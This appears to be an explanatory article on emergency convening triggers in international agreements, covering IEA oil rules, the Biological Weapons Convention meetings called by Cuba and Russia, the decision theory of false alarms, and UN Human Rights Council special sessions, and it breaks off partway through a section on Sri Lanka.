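# Misuse, evasion and false alarms in emergency convening triggers

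## What is an emergency convening trigger, and how can it fail?

An emergency convening trigger is a rule under which the parties to an international agreement can be called together, or must meet, outside their normal schedule when a stated event, finding or request occurs. Treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons contain such rules, and so do the arrangements governments use for oil shortages and epidemics. Full meetings of the parties are often held only once a year, which is too slow for a suspected weapons test, an outbreak or a sudden loss of fuel.

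### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts, in order: an event, a report or request that draws attention to it, a filter, a meeting, and a decision. The filter is any step at which someone can stop the request before it leads to a meeting or inspection.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded in 1974, has a trigger with a deadline for almost every step. Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the triggering event is a loss of oil supply, actual or reasonably expected, of at least 7% of the members' average daily consumption. The agency's secretariat, its permanent staff, reports the loss in a formal finding. A committee of members then has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report to the Governing Board, which must meet within 48 hours. The emergency measures require each country to cut its consumption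 by 7% and the members to share out the oil they have. These measures go ahead unless the Board votes by a special majority, within a final 48 hours, to stop, reduce or reschedule them. The process takes at most eight days from the finding to the confirmation of the measures.

The secretariat screens claims of a shortage first. A member government that believes supply has fallen past the threshold for convening can ask the secretariat for a finding, which takes effect unless governments block it. If the secretariat makes no finding within 72 hours, the government can still have the committee meet and report to the Board, but the measures then need a majority in favour.

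According to the IEA's own history, industrial countries could not respond together to the oil crisis of 1973–74 without a political decision in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, where every member had to agree. The IEA's founders therefore made the first step technical and gave it to civil servants.

Weapons treaties differ on whether an inspection goes ahead when the treaty's council is divided. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another party's territory, and the convention's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours.

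### Who or what sets it off

Some triggers need only a party's request. Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, any party can ask for a consultative meeting without a vote. An informal meeting on procedure follows within 30 days and the formal meeting within 60. UN Geneva records two uses, by Cuba in 1997 and by Russia in 2022. Russia's request concerned allegations about laboratories in Ukraine.

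Other triggers depend on an official's finding. In March 2026, when war in the Middle East was severely restricting oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz, the IEA's Executive Director judged the situation serious enough to convene an extraordinary meeting of member governments. The next day, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves (IEA, 2026). The head of the World Health Organization can similarly convene an Emergency Committee, and WHO (2026) reports using this power for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The head can also declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alert.

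A few triggers work automatically, based on a measured or recorded fact. Under the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), the Assembly meets within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the matter.

Most facts that matter in an emergency are harder to establish than whether a permanent member has cast a veto, and a numerical threshold in a treaty can look more automatic than it is. To calculate the 7% loss, the IEA's staff have to estimate how much oil the world has lost, using information from governments, diplomats and oil companies. In 1980 Ulf Lantzke, then Executive Director, added further conditions in a letter to the members, excluding strikes, ordinary market fluctuations and shortages that were about to end. Individual countries suffered 7% shortfalls,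 and Sweden formally asked the agency to act in 1979. But according to the IEA's history, by the mid-1990s the members had never activated the sharing system and had found other solutions each time.

### Two kinds of error

With hindsight, a decision to meet or not to meet has one of four outcomes.

| | The emergency was real | The emergency was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **A meeting took place** | Justified alarm | False alarm |
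| **No meeting took place in time** | Missed alarm | Justified silence |

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the same four outcomes for any yes-or-no judgement on ambiguous evidence, such as a doctor reading a mammogram or a commuter looking at the sky. How often each error occurs depends partly on how well the evidence separates real cases from harmless ones and partly on where the decision-maker sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but produces more needless meetings, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing missed emergencies without adding false alarms requires better evidence, which can reduce both.

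Real cases do not always fit the table. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest over the island. The officers of the meeting that followed reported that they could reach no "definitive conclusion", so the alarm may have been justified or false. Cases are also hard to classify when governments prevent an emergency because they met, since the threat can seem minor afterwards.

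### When a meeting is worth calling

If both errors are unavoidable, the parties need to know how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. That number depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the harm from a needless meeting and L the harm from a missed emergency.

- Calling the meeting wastes C if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
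- Staying silent costs L if there is one, so its expected cost is p × L.

Calling is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to

**p > C / (C + L)**

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for making machine-learning probabilities trustworthy, gives the same formula for software that sorts cases into two classes. If missing an emergency is 20 times as harmful as holding a needless meeting, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that probability, 20 of every 21 meetings will be needless. They are still just worth calling, because the 20 needless meetings together do as much harm as missing the one emergency would. A long run of needless meetings therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is too low.

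*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) puts numbers on Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his warnings could then be false. The paper's formula for this threshold is C/L rather than C/(C + L), because the villagers lose the hour's work whether or not there is a wolf. The two formulas agree if L in the second means the additional harm of a missed emergency compared with one met in time.

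The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer values from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a council that will not meet until it thinks an emergency is more likely than not is treating an unnecessary meeting as at least as harmful as a missed emergency, a valuation few governments would defend openly. For models that predict crises, *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* recommends settling such preferences in advance and deriving the threshold from them. In tests on real and simulated data, this gave stable thresholds and predictions at least as good as before.

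C and L are much harder to estimate for a treaty than for sheep. C includes time as well as the expense of hotel rooms and interpreters. According to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, there is no budget for an Article V meeting, free dates in the disarmament calendar are extremely hard to find, and the 1997 process took six months. A contentious meeting may also worsen relations between the parties. L can be enormous, and some parties would bear more of it than others. The rule also needs an honest, well-founded estimate of p, which a government with a stake in the outcome may be unable or unwilling to give.

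### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Because real emergencies are rare, most alarms can be false even when the test behind them is fairly accurate. In a hypothetical example, a secretariat receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 concern real emergencies. Its staff use a test that catches 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports. The test flags 9 real emergencies and about 50 harmless reports (5% of 990), so only about 15% of the flagged reports concern real emergencies.

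Even a test that is right 90% or 95% of the time will raise mostly false alarms when there are 99 harmless reports for every real one, because the small share of harmless reports it gets wrong outnumbers the large share of real ones it gets right.

The flagged reports may still deserve a meeting. Under the losses assumed above, the threshold for meeting is 4.8%, and 15% of flagged reports are real. Only about 1 in 940 unflagged reports is real, far below the threshold. Meeting on every flagged report and no others would lead to a total loss of about 70, with 50 from needless meetings and 20 from the one missed emergency. The loss would be 200 if the parties never met and 990 if they met on every report.

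Suppose the staff loosened the test so that it caught all ten emergencies but wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless reports. The parties would avoid the missed emergency but hold 198 needless meetings instead of 50. The change would be worthwhile if a missed emergency cost 200, but not at the cost of 20 assumed here.

### Three failures

This arithmetic assumes that whoever decides weighs the losses to the parties as a group. But callers, the states or officials who ask for an emergency meeting, may have other aims. A government that wants a platform for an accusation, or to tie up an organisation's time, gains from the meeting itself. Its own C is then below zero, so it will misuse the trigger by calling a meeting even if it knows there is no emergency, and the other parties will bear the loss.

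Evasion comes from reporting parties, the governments or companies that hold the information on which a trigger depends. A government that announces an outbreak may lose trade and tourists within days, while much of the harm from silence falls on its neighbours. Suppose it would lose 5 from a needless report and would bear only 5 of the 20 in total harm from a missed emergency. Its own threshold for reporting is then a 5/(5 + 5), or 50%, chance of an emergency, while the group would want to hear at 4.8%. A reporting party may delay its report, or keep an activity just below the size at which it must report. Either way the alarm is missed, and the other parties may not find out for a long time.

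In the third failure, alert fatigue, the audience for an alarm (the governments, officials and members of the public who are supposed to act on it) responds less after many alarms that seemed needless. This can happen even when callers and reporting parties are honest. If people act on only a quarter of alarms, a meeting about a real emergency prevents an average loss of 5 instead of 20. The threshold for calling a meeting then rises from 4.8% to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, so the flagged reports in the example, 15% of which are real, no longer justify one.

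Roulston and Smith model an audience whose willingness to act depends on how often past warnings proved false. In their simplest case, with forecast probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best threshold for issuing a warning is about 58%, even when acting on it costs almost nothing. The UK Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But where confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces expected costs by less than 5%. Such an audience acts only when the forecaster is almost certain, and forecasters are seldom that certain about rare events.

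## What happens when a state calls an emergency meeting to press a false accusation?

A government that wants a platform for an accusation faces few obstacles under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans the development, acquisition and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In Article V the parties promise only to consult one another and cooperate to solve problems. At review conferences in 1980, 1986 and 1991, they set up a procedure for this, the formal consultative meeting. A state requests one by writing to any of the three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It doesn't need a vote or prior talks with the accused, and all the states that attend share the cost.

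Two states have used the procedure. Cuba stopped pressing its accusation after six months, but Russia was still repeating a version of its accusation four years later.

### Cuba and the crop pest, 1997

On 21 October 1996 a US State Department crop-spraying aircraft flew over Cuba on its way to Grand Cayman, and a Cuban airliner reported that it seemed to be spraying something. Eight weeks later officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that feeds on crops. According to VERTIC's *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), a newsletter report from a verification research group, Cuba argued that the pest had never appeared in the country before. The outbreak was 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba closest to any infested country, and Cuban scientists dated it to about the time of the flight.

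Cuba tried other channels for six months before it called a meeting. Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher on biological and chemical weapons, reconstructed the steps from the documents in The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022):

- On 26 December 1996 Cuba asked US diplomats in Havana to explain the flight. They answered in February that the pilot had released smoke to show the airliner where he was.
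- In March 1997 Cuba informed the UN Secretary-General of the outbreak and asked the Food and Agriculture Organization for help against the pest.
- On 28 April it made its accusation in a note to the Secretary-General. The State Department called this "deliberate disinformation" and said that the aircraft's spray tank had been full of fuel.
- On 13 May it raised the matter in the UN Disarmament Commission, which took no action.
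- On 30 June, after a second letter to the Secretary-General, it asked Russia to convene the parties under Article V.

The meeting ran from 25 to 27 August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. Some governments doubted that the convention covered insects, but they agreed to hear Cuba's case. Cuba and the United States had only the first day to argue their cases. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions but did not press the request after the United States objected. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some parties thought the time had been too short to resolve everything, while others thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult.

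The parties then allowed a month for comments, including from technical experts, and twelve states sent them. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all parties about the accusation, which remains unproven. He attributed the lack of a definitive conclusion partly to the technical complexity of the subject and partly to the time that had passed.

Zanders points out that neither side did all it could to settle the facts. Cuba could have asked the Secretary-General to investigate under a separate UN procedure for alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and the United States could have asked for genetic tests to find out where the insects came from. He still thinks the meeting managed the conflict well, because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree.

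### Russia and the Ukrainian laboratories, 2022

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it alleged that Ukrainian laboratories supported by the US Defense Department were part of a military biological programme. The department had supported Ukrainian laboratories since 2005 under a programme that began as a way to keep Soviet weapons, materials and expertise from spreading. Russia had been a partner in that US programme for many years. Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy disrupted*, count 46 Ukrainian facilities that received this support and describe their work as peaceful, including disease surveillance and the development of diagnostics.

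Russia first took the accusation to the UN Security Council, which met to discuss it on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May (Quinn, 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*). Each time, UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. They suggested pursuing the matter through Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention.

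On 13 June Russia sent the United States a set of questions and asked for a reply within ten days, according to *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023). The United States answered on 23 June that it could barely read the attached documents, asked for legible copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia rejected this on 28 June and requested the formal meeting on 29 June, 16 days after sending its questions. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine.

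After an informal meeting on procedure on 27 July, the formal meeting opened briefly on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Eighty-nine parties attended, along with Syria, which has signed but not ratified the convention. The sessions were private, though states could publish their papers. Russia concentrated on four matters, and the accused and their allies responded to each.

- **Stored pathogens.** Russia said that an institute in Odesa held 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax, too many for a country without recent mass outbreaks. The British ambassador, Liddle (2022), in *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, replied that the term was ambiguous and that both diseases occur in the region. He cited 32 incidents of anthrax infection in Ukraine between 1997 and 2022.
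- **Drones.** Russia said that Turkish drones could carry equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol. Liddle pointed out that in the letter Russia offered as proof, the manufacturer had written that they could not.
- **Patents.** Russia cited US patents, including one for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes. The United States answered that a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention and gives nobody permission to build it. It added that Russia had issued similar patents, as Quinn (2022), in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*, reports.
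- **Funding.** Russia treated US military money for the laboratories as a violation in itself. The United States and its allies replied that Article X of the convention encourages cooperation for peaceful purposes.

In *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter in the 2023 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Lentzos sorted the participants by their published statements.

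| Position on the charges | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had violated the convention | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and said there were questions to answer | 8 |
| Supported the convention and the procedure without taking sides | 12 |
| Rejected the charges | 42 |
| Attended but published no view | 25 |
| Accused | 2 |

In the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), the parties stated that they had reached no consensus on the outcome, but they adopted the report itself by consensus.

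Russia then invoked Article VI, which no state had used before. Under it, a party that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence". Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October with a draft resolution to set up a commission of the Council's 15 members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, two days after the start of the convention's Ninth Review Conference. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

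### Russia's defence of its conduct

Russia's representatives have argued that they used the procedure in good faith and in full accordance with the rules. They are right about the rules, since Article V lets any party raise any problem with the convention's application. In the final report, all the parties, including the accused, noted that the consultation had been "fully in conformity" with the procedure agreed in 1991. The parties had used the same words about Cuba's meeting.

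The evidence suggests that Russia did not act in good faith. On the first day of the September sessions, other delegations discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the meeting's outcome. The Russian delegation also kept raising matters without the advance notice it should have given. One diplomat told Zanders privately that Russia had no interest in answers and wanted to justify the war and put its opponents on the defensive. An anonymous remark from a participant is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Russia's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in May, that only the "special military operation" could stop the laboratories' dangerous activity. A satisfactory answer in Geneva would have undermined that justification for the invasion.

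Russia's other main argument is that the answers were inadequate, and the head of its delegation said at the close that the overwhelming majority of its claims had gone unanswered. China made a milder version of this complaint in the Security Council and called an investigation reasonable. The published record doesn't support Russia's version, since the United States and Ukraine gave technical presentations and replied to the points in Russia's written questions. Many of the documents Russia presented as captured secrets had been on public websites for years, and US officials had discussed the projects' funding in open congressional hearings.

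Russia's complaint that nobody can check what states declare about their own laboratories has more substance. UN officials said they knew of no weapons programme, but they conceded that they could not investigate, so their statement was weaker than a finding that none existed. Russia's delegates blamed the United States, which in 2001 had blocked a protocol with verification measures, but did not mention that US officials had since expressed interest in new talks.

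Russia also claimed that only Western countries disputed its evidence. Thirty-five of the 42 states that rejected the charges did so in a single European Union statement, and 37 states took no side or kept silent. Few governments outside the West were willing to contradict Russia, but even fewer were willing to agree with it. Iran, one of the eight sympathetic states, went no further than supporting Russia's right to ask and saying that the United States should clarify matters.

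### What the accused gained from the hearing

At the meeting in Geneva, Ukraine could answer the charges in detail before 89 parties. It had not had that chance in the Security Council, where it was not a member and, according to The Trench, took no part in the three sessions on the laboratories. Governments published more than 70 papers from the Geneva meeting, so readers can compare the charges with the replies. The only official papers from the 1997 meeting are a short report and a follow-up letter.

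The hearing also made it harder for Russia to win the Council's support for a commission. Six of the Council's 15 members had rejected the charges in Geneva before the vote, and Lentzos found that the 310-page dossier Russia submitted contained the same information as before. The elected members coordinated their abstentions to avoid showing divisions among themselves. Several said after the vote that a state can't simply reuse evidence that has failed to convince another formal body. They also abstained because Russia had not said how the commission would work, and Mexico thought it unrealistic to set one up and receive its report within 28 days.

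The meeting also had drawbacks. The accused and their allies had to send experts and prepare rebuttals to a charge that the caller had no intention of withdrawing. More than half of the convention's members stayed away, and a quarter of those who came published no opinion. Psychologists have found that repetition makes even implausible claims more believable, so a meeting that persuades nobody at the time can still leave some suspicion.

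For the parties as a group, the meeting was clearly a false alarm. It is less clear whether a filter that blocked it would have left them better off. Russia was already making the charge in the Security Council and at press conferences. Without the meeting, it would have kept making the charge, and the accused would have lost their best opportunity to answer it.

### The cost at the Review Conference

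The heaviest costs probably came afterwards, when the dispute moved to the Ninth Review Conference of November and December 2022. These conferences take place every five years or so and are the convention's main decision-making body. To measure the damage, the first author of *Diplomacy disrupted* listened to every publicly available recording of the conference. She timed each statement about the Russian allegations or matters arising from them and sorted the statements into five types:

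- explicit discussion of the charges
- veiled references to them
- discussion of two Russian proposals connected with them
- discussion of how to record the use of Articles V and VI in the conference's Final Document
- interruptions on points of order

She and a second researcher then independently coded the Russian delegation's statements by how they presented the charges, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

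The allegations and related matters took up 184.95 minutes, or 5.47% of the recorded time, about the length of one of the conference's three-hour sessions. Russia spoke for 83.5 of those minutes, the Western group of states for 46.5 and the Eastern European group for 29.2. In explicit discussion of the charges, speakers spent 49 minutes presenting them as legitimate and 45.1 minutes presenting them as illegitimate. China accounted for about three of the supportive minutes and Russia for the rest. Most of the rebuttals lasted less than a minute and contained little argument. The detailed replies had come in September, in a meeting closed to the public.

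The dispute did more damage by blocking other business than by taking up time. When a NATO representative began to criticise Russia's "campaign of disinformation", the Russian delegation interrupted on a point of order and argued that international organisations had no formal right to speak. The president deferred the question to private talks, which failed, and the organisations still waiting never gave their statements. Russia also opposed a proposal from Panama on the equal participation of women and men, and one from France, Senegal and Togo for an online platform on laboratory safety, saying that the conference should deal with alleged violations first. Because the conference decides by consensus, Russia's opposition kept both proposals out of the agreed decisions.

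The conference also ended without a Final Declaration, the part of the Final Document that reviews how the convention has worked since the last conference. Russia insisted on a sentence recording that its concerns remained unresolved. The United States, Ukraine and others were willing to record only that a party had used Articles V and VI that year. With time running out, the president cut the entire section. Russia blamed "one country", meaning the United States. Zanders holds Russia responsible, because it refused to acknowledge how the September meeting and the Security Council vote had ended. Either side could have saved the declaration by giving way, but Russia was asking for more. Its sentence would have kept the accusation open in an official document, while the US version stated an undisputed fact.

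Sundelson and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. Six of the 30 scheduled sessions were wholly or partly closed and nobody recorded the informal talks, so 184.95 minutes is probably an underestimate. One person did all the timing. The war also makes it hard to separate the effect of the allegations from that of general hostility, and Russia might have interrupted NATO's representative whatever the topic.

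The study also has no comparison case, so it can't show what would have happened without the formal meeting in September. Russia would probably have raised the laboratories at the conference anyway. The earlier meeting may have saved some time there, because several delegations kept their replies short, saying the parties had already discussed the charges. It may also have lost time, because Russia's use of Articles V and VI led to an argument about how to record it. Only the direct exchanges over the charges took longer than that argument. Review conferences have also gone wrong without a false accusation. The one in 2001 failed, and the one in 2016 ended without agreement on a programme of work.

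Even in 2022, the parties agreed to set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its topics.

### Why the dispute did not end

Under Article V, any agreed conclusion on the substance needs the consent of everyone present, including the accuser and the accused. Jozef Goldblat, an expert on international law, saw this difficulty in 1972, when he wrote that consultation was redundant between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war. Zanders draws the same lesson from both cases. More time or better science in 1997 would not have changed the result, because Cuba and the United States would still both have had to accept any conclusion.

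In principle, the parties could have made a decision without consensus in 2022. They had adopted the rules of procedure of the 2016 Review Conference, which allow a decision by special majority if there is still no consensus after a 48-hour delay. The final report mentions no such vote. With 37 states neutral or silent, neither side could have been sure of winning one.

The consensus rule also protects a state that abuses the procedure. Liddle told the meeting that Russia's presentation was an abuse of the parties' time and resources, and the US representative called it an abuse of Article V itself. The meeting could not adopt either charge as a finding unless Russia agreed. Unlike the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention has no clause against abuse, and adding one would require consensus. So would a limit on repeating allegations that a formal meeting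 has already discussed, a remedy that Sundelson and colleagues mention. They think states are unlikely to agree on such a limit for now, and suggest briefing delegates in advance on the claims they can expect to hear and how to answer them.

The parties had no agreed way to weigh the evidence, and the convention has no body that could collect more. The Secretary-General's procedure for investigating the alleged use of weapons might have suited Cuba's case, but not Russia's, which was about research. The war would also have made it harder to visit the laboratories. UN investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter facilities on its territory that Russian troops controlled, and Russia had held the documents and samples there for months.

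An independent investigation might not have satisfied Russia. Russia had rejected international inspectors' findings on chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2018 it turned down an invitation to visit a laboratory in Georgia that it had made similar charges about. Governments that had not taken sides would have been the most likely to benefit from a neutral report. The twelve neutral states at the September meeting made this point when they argued that a verification procedure would resolve questions like Russia's.

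The charges also kept changing. After the United States and Ukraine prepared answers to Russia's questions, Russia asked different ones. In August 2023 its delegates raised the laboratories again in the new working group. When the chair said that the subject was not on the agenda, they put it there by submitting a paper with further questions. Ukraine again rejected the allegations, according to SIPRI. The next day Russia told the group that a party may use Article V as many times as it likes, and said it might resume the process if it obtained new evidence.

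Cuba's case had ended just as inconclusively, and the rules would have let Cuba call a second meeting in 1998. The dispute ended because Cuba chose not to continue it. The procedure has no other way to close a case, so an accuser who benefits from the accusation can keep the case open indefinitely.

### The convention's meetings since then

The dispute over NATO's statement continued after the conference. At the annual meeting of the parties in 2023, Russia refused to adopt the rules of procedure unless they barred international and non-governmental organisations from speaking. Other states objected, and delegates in Geneva waited while the chair tried and failed to find a compromise. In December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) repeated that its concerns had received no response and "remain open".

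By 2025 most of the convention's business had moved to the working group. Richard Guthrie, a long-standing observer of the convention, covers the group's two-week session that August in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), one of a series of daily reports. The Review Conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. Guthrie's reports on the opening days of the two sessions in 2026 describe disputes about money, the scope of verification and the powers of future meetings, but no new clash over the Ukrainian laboratories. But the reports are selective, so Russia may have raised the subject without Guthrie mentioning it.

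At the 2022 Review Conference, Russia proposed a form on which states would declare their biological activities outside their own territory. In August 2026 it made a milder demand, that the working group's report say the parties should consider existing proposals, including Russia's own on overseas military laboratories, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that have objected to the general direction of the draft. But the 2022 dispute does not explain all of the slow progress. In the first days of the session, the United States also held out against other delegations on several points, including whether donors other than states parties could contribute funds.

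Outside the working group, Russian officials have repeated the accusation in more general terms. Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's state news agency, quotes a September video address in which Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that the military biological activities of "a number of countries" abroad raised serious questions. He named none of them. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that in October Russia and 17 other countries called on the Secretary-General to review the procedure for investigating alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons.

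By 18 August 2026 the working group had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text of its report. Its chair had set aside the question of whether the new bodies should work by consensus, because opinions were too far apart. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a Review Conference in 2027. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the parties agree that this conference should set up a further working group on compliance and verification, but they don't yet agree on what it should cover. In February the United States wanted it to focus on the bans on developing and keeping biological weapons, while many others wanted it to cover more of the convention.

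## Does a low bar for calling sessions make their use selective?

Russia needed no other state's support to call the 2022 meeting on biological weapons. The bar is slightly higher at the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. A special session there needs the support of a third of the members, or 16 states. The Council then normally meets within five working days. In February 2021 the British ambassador requested a session on the crisis in Myanmar on a Monday and the Council met that Friday, according to the Universal Rights Group, a think tank in Geneva.

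The Human Rights Council replaced the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2006. Freedman, a legal scholar, attributes the Commission's demise largely to politicisation, meaning that states and regional groups used it to pursue their own agendas. In *New Mechanisms of the UN Human Rights Council* (Freedman, 2011), she notes that a quarter of the Commission's resolutions on particular countries over 60 years concerned Israel and none dealt with abuses in China. According to Global Issues' *Old and new challenges for the Human Rights Council* (2026), Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged the new Council's members on its first day to avoid "political point-scoring or petty manoeuvre". Special sessions were supposed to help by letting the Council respond to grave crises as they occurred.

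### Forty sessions in twenty years

By 5 December 2026 members had called 40 special sessions, including one due to open two days later.

| Subject | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territories (8) and Lebanon (1) | 9 | 22.5% |
| Syria | 5 | 12.5% |
| Myanmar | 4 | 10% |
| Sudan, including Darfur | 4 | 10% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2 | 5% |
| Iran | 2 | 5% |
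| Other countries and conflicts, one session each | 12 | 30% |
| Global food and financial crises | 2 | 5% |

Western governments, usually European Union members, the United Kingdom or the United States, led or co-led about 19 of the 40 requests. Arab and Islamic states led about 12. African or Latin American governments, or the country concerned, made the other nine or so, as Ukraine did in 2022. Several requests were joint, so assigning them differently would change these figures slightly.

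Both main groups that request sessions have been selective. Arab and Islamic states made all nine requests about Israel, and their other requests concerned Afghanistan and the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Western governments led no requests about Israel or a Western country.

### The charge over Israel

Critics often cite the figure in UN Watch's *UN rights council calls 9th urgent session on Israel* (2021) that more than 35% of sessions critical of particular countries had targeted Israel. UN Watch, a group that campaigns against what it sees as UN bias against Israel, counted 30 sessions up to May 2021 and classed 24 of them as critical of particular countries. It counted nine as targeting Israel, which is 30% of all 30 sessions. The Universal Rights Group counts eight because it includes only sessions on the Palestinian territories, which excludes the one on Lebanon in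 August 2006.

The choice of period affects the result much more than these differences in counting. Six of the first 12 sessions, up to October 2009, concerned Israel, and three of the 28 since then have. None of the ten most recent sessions did. Tuominen, in *How has the UN Human Rights Council Succeeded in Addressing Serious Violations*, also finds that the Council considered several other countries after 2014. The charge therefore describes the early years well, but the pattern has since changed, although the one-third rule has not.

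The rule may still have contributed to the early concentration, because some groups could meet the threshold more easily than others. In 2006 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), then called the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, held 17 of the 47 seats, enough to call a session without outside support. The Western group has seven seats and the Eastern European group six, so even together they need three more signatures.

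### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the sessions on Israel point to how serious the events were. The Council met during or soon after the wars in Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza in 2009, 2014 and 2021, and after Israeli forces killed about 60 Palestinians at the Gaza border on one day in May 2018. These emergencies were real. UN Watch complains that the sessions on Israel contained no condemnation of Hamas, the armed group that controlled Gaza, but that concerns whether the resolutions were fair to both sides more than whether the Council should have met.

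Some crises have never had a special session, and their severity does not explain why. The Council has never held one on Yemen, where the UN Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021. Nor has it held one on North Korea or Venezuela, though it has dealt with all three countries at regular sessions. Even with a low bar, a session happens only if enough states want to call it. For Yemen, the states most likely to do so were involved in the war. Saudi Arabia and other Arab states were fighting there, and the United States and the United Kingdom were supplying them with weapons.

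Supporters also say that callers turned to the Human Rights Council because the Security Council was closed to them. On 11 November 2006 the United States vetoed a Security Council draft on Israel's operations in Gaza, and four days later the Human Rights Council held a special session on them. But vetoes can't be the whole explanation, because the United States repeatedly vetoed drafts on the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and nobody called a special session on Gaza. By then the callers had other options. The General Assembly was meeting on Gaza in an emergency special session, which members can reopen on request. The Human Rights Council also had a standing commission of inquiry, which it had created at its special session in May 2021. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Opens Special Session* (2021) records speakers calling for one.

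The range of the Council's other sessions is the strongest evidence in its favour. Norway.no's *Special Sessions of the Human Rights Council* lists six between November 2021 and February 2025: two on Sudan and one each on Ethiopia, Ukraine, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The next two were one on El Fasher in Sudan and one on Iran. A higher bar would have made many of these sessions harder to call, since Western callers had to look for signatures outside their own groups.

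Forty calls in twenty years, or two a year, is also a low rate. Selectivity here does harm mostly through missed alarms, which depend on who sits on the Council as well as on the threshold. In December 2015 the Council held a session on violence in Burundi about two weeks before Burundi took a seat, as the Universal Rights Group pointed out at the time. Burundi won a seat again in 2026, when candidates filled all 15 vacancies without competition, according to *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026), by the civil society alliance CIVICUS. CIVICUS also found that the Council had ignored several current crises at its autumn session and that many members had abstained on key votes.

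### Sri Lanka, 2009

A state that gets a session may not get the result it wants. In May 2009 the Sri Lankan army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, after a civil war of more than 25 years. Hundreds of thousands of civilians had been trapped in the fighting or were now in government camps. Germany requested a special session with the support of 17 members, one more than it needed, and the Council met on 26 and 27 May. The High Commissioner for Human Rights, Navi Pillay, called for an independent inquiry into what both sides had done.

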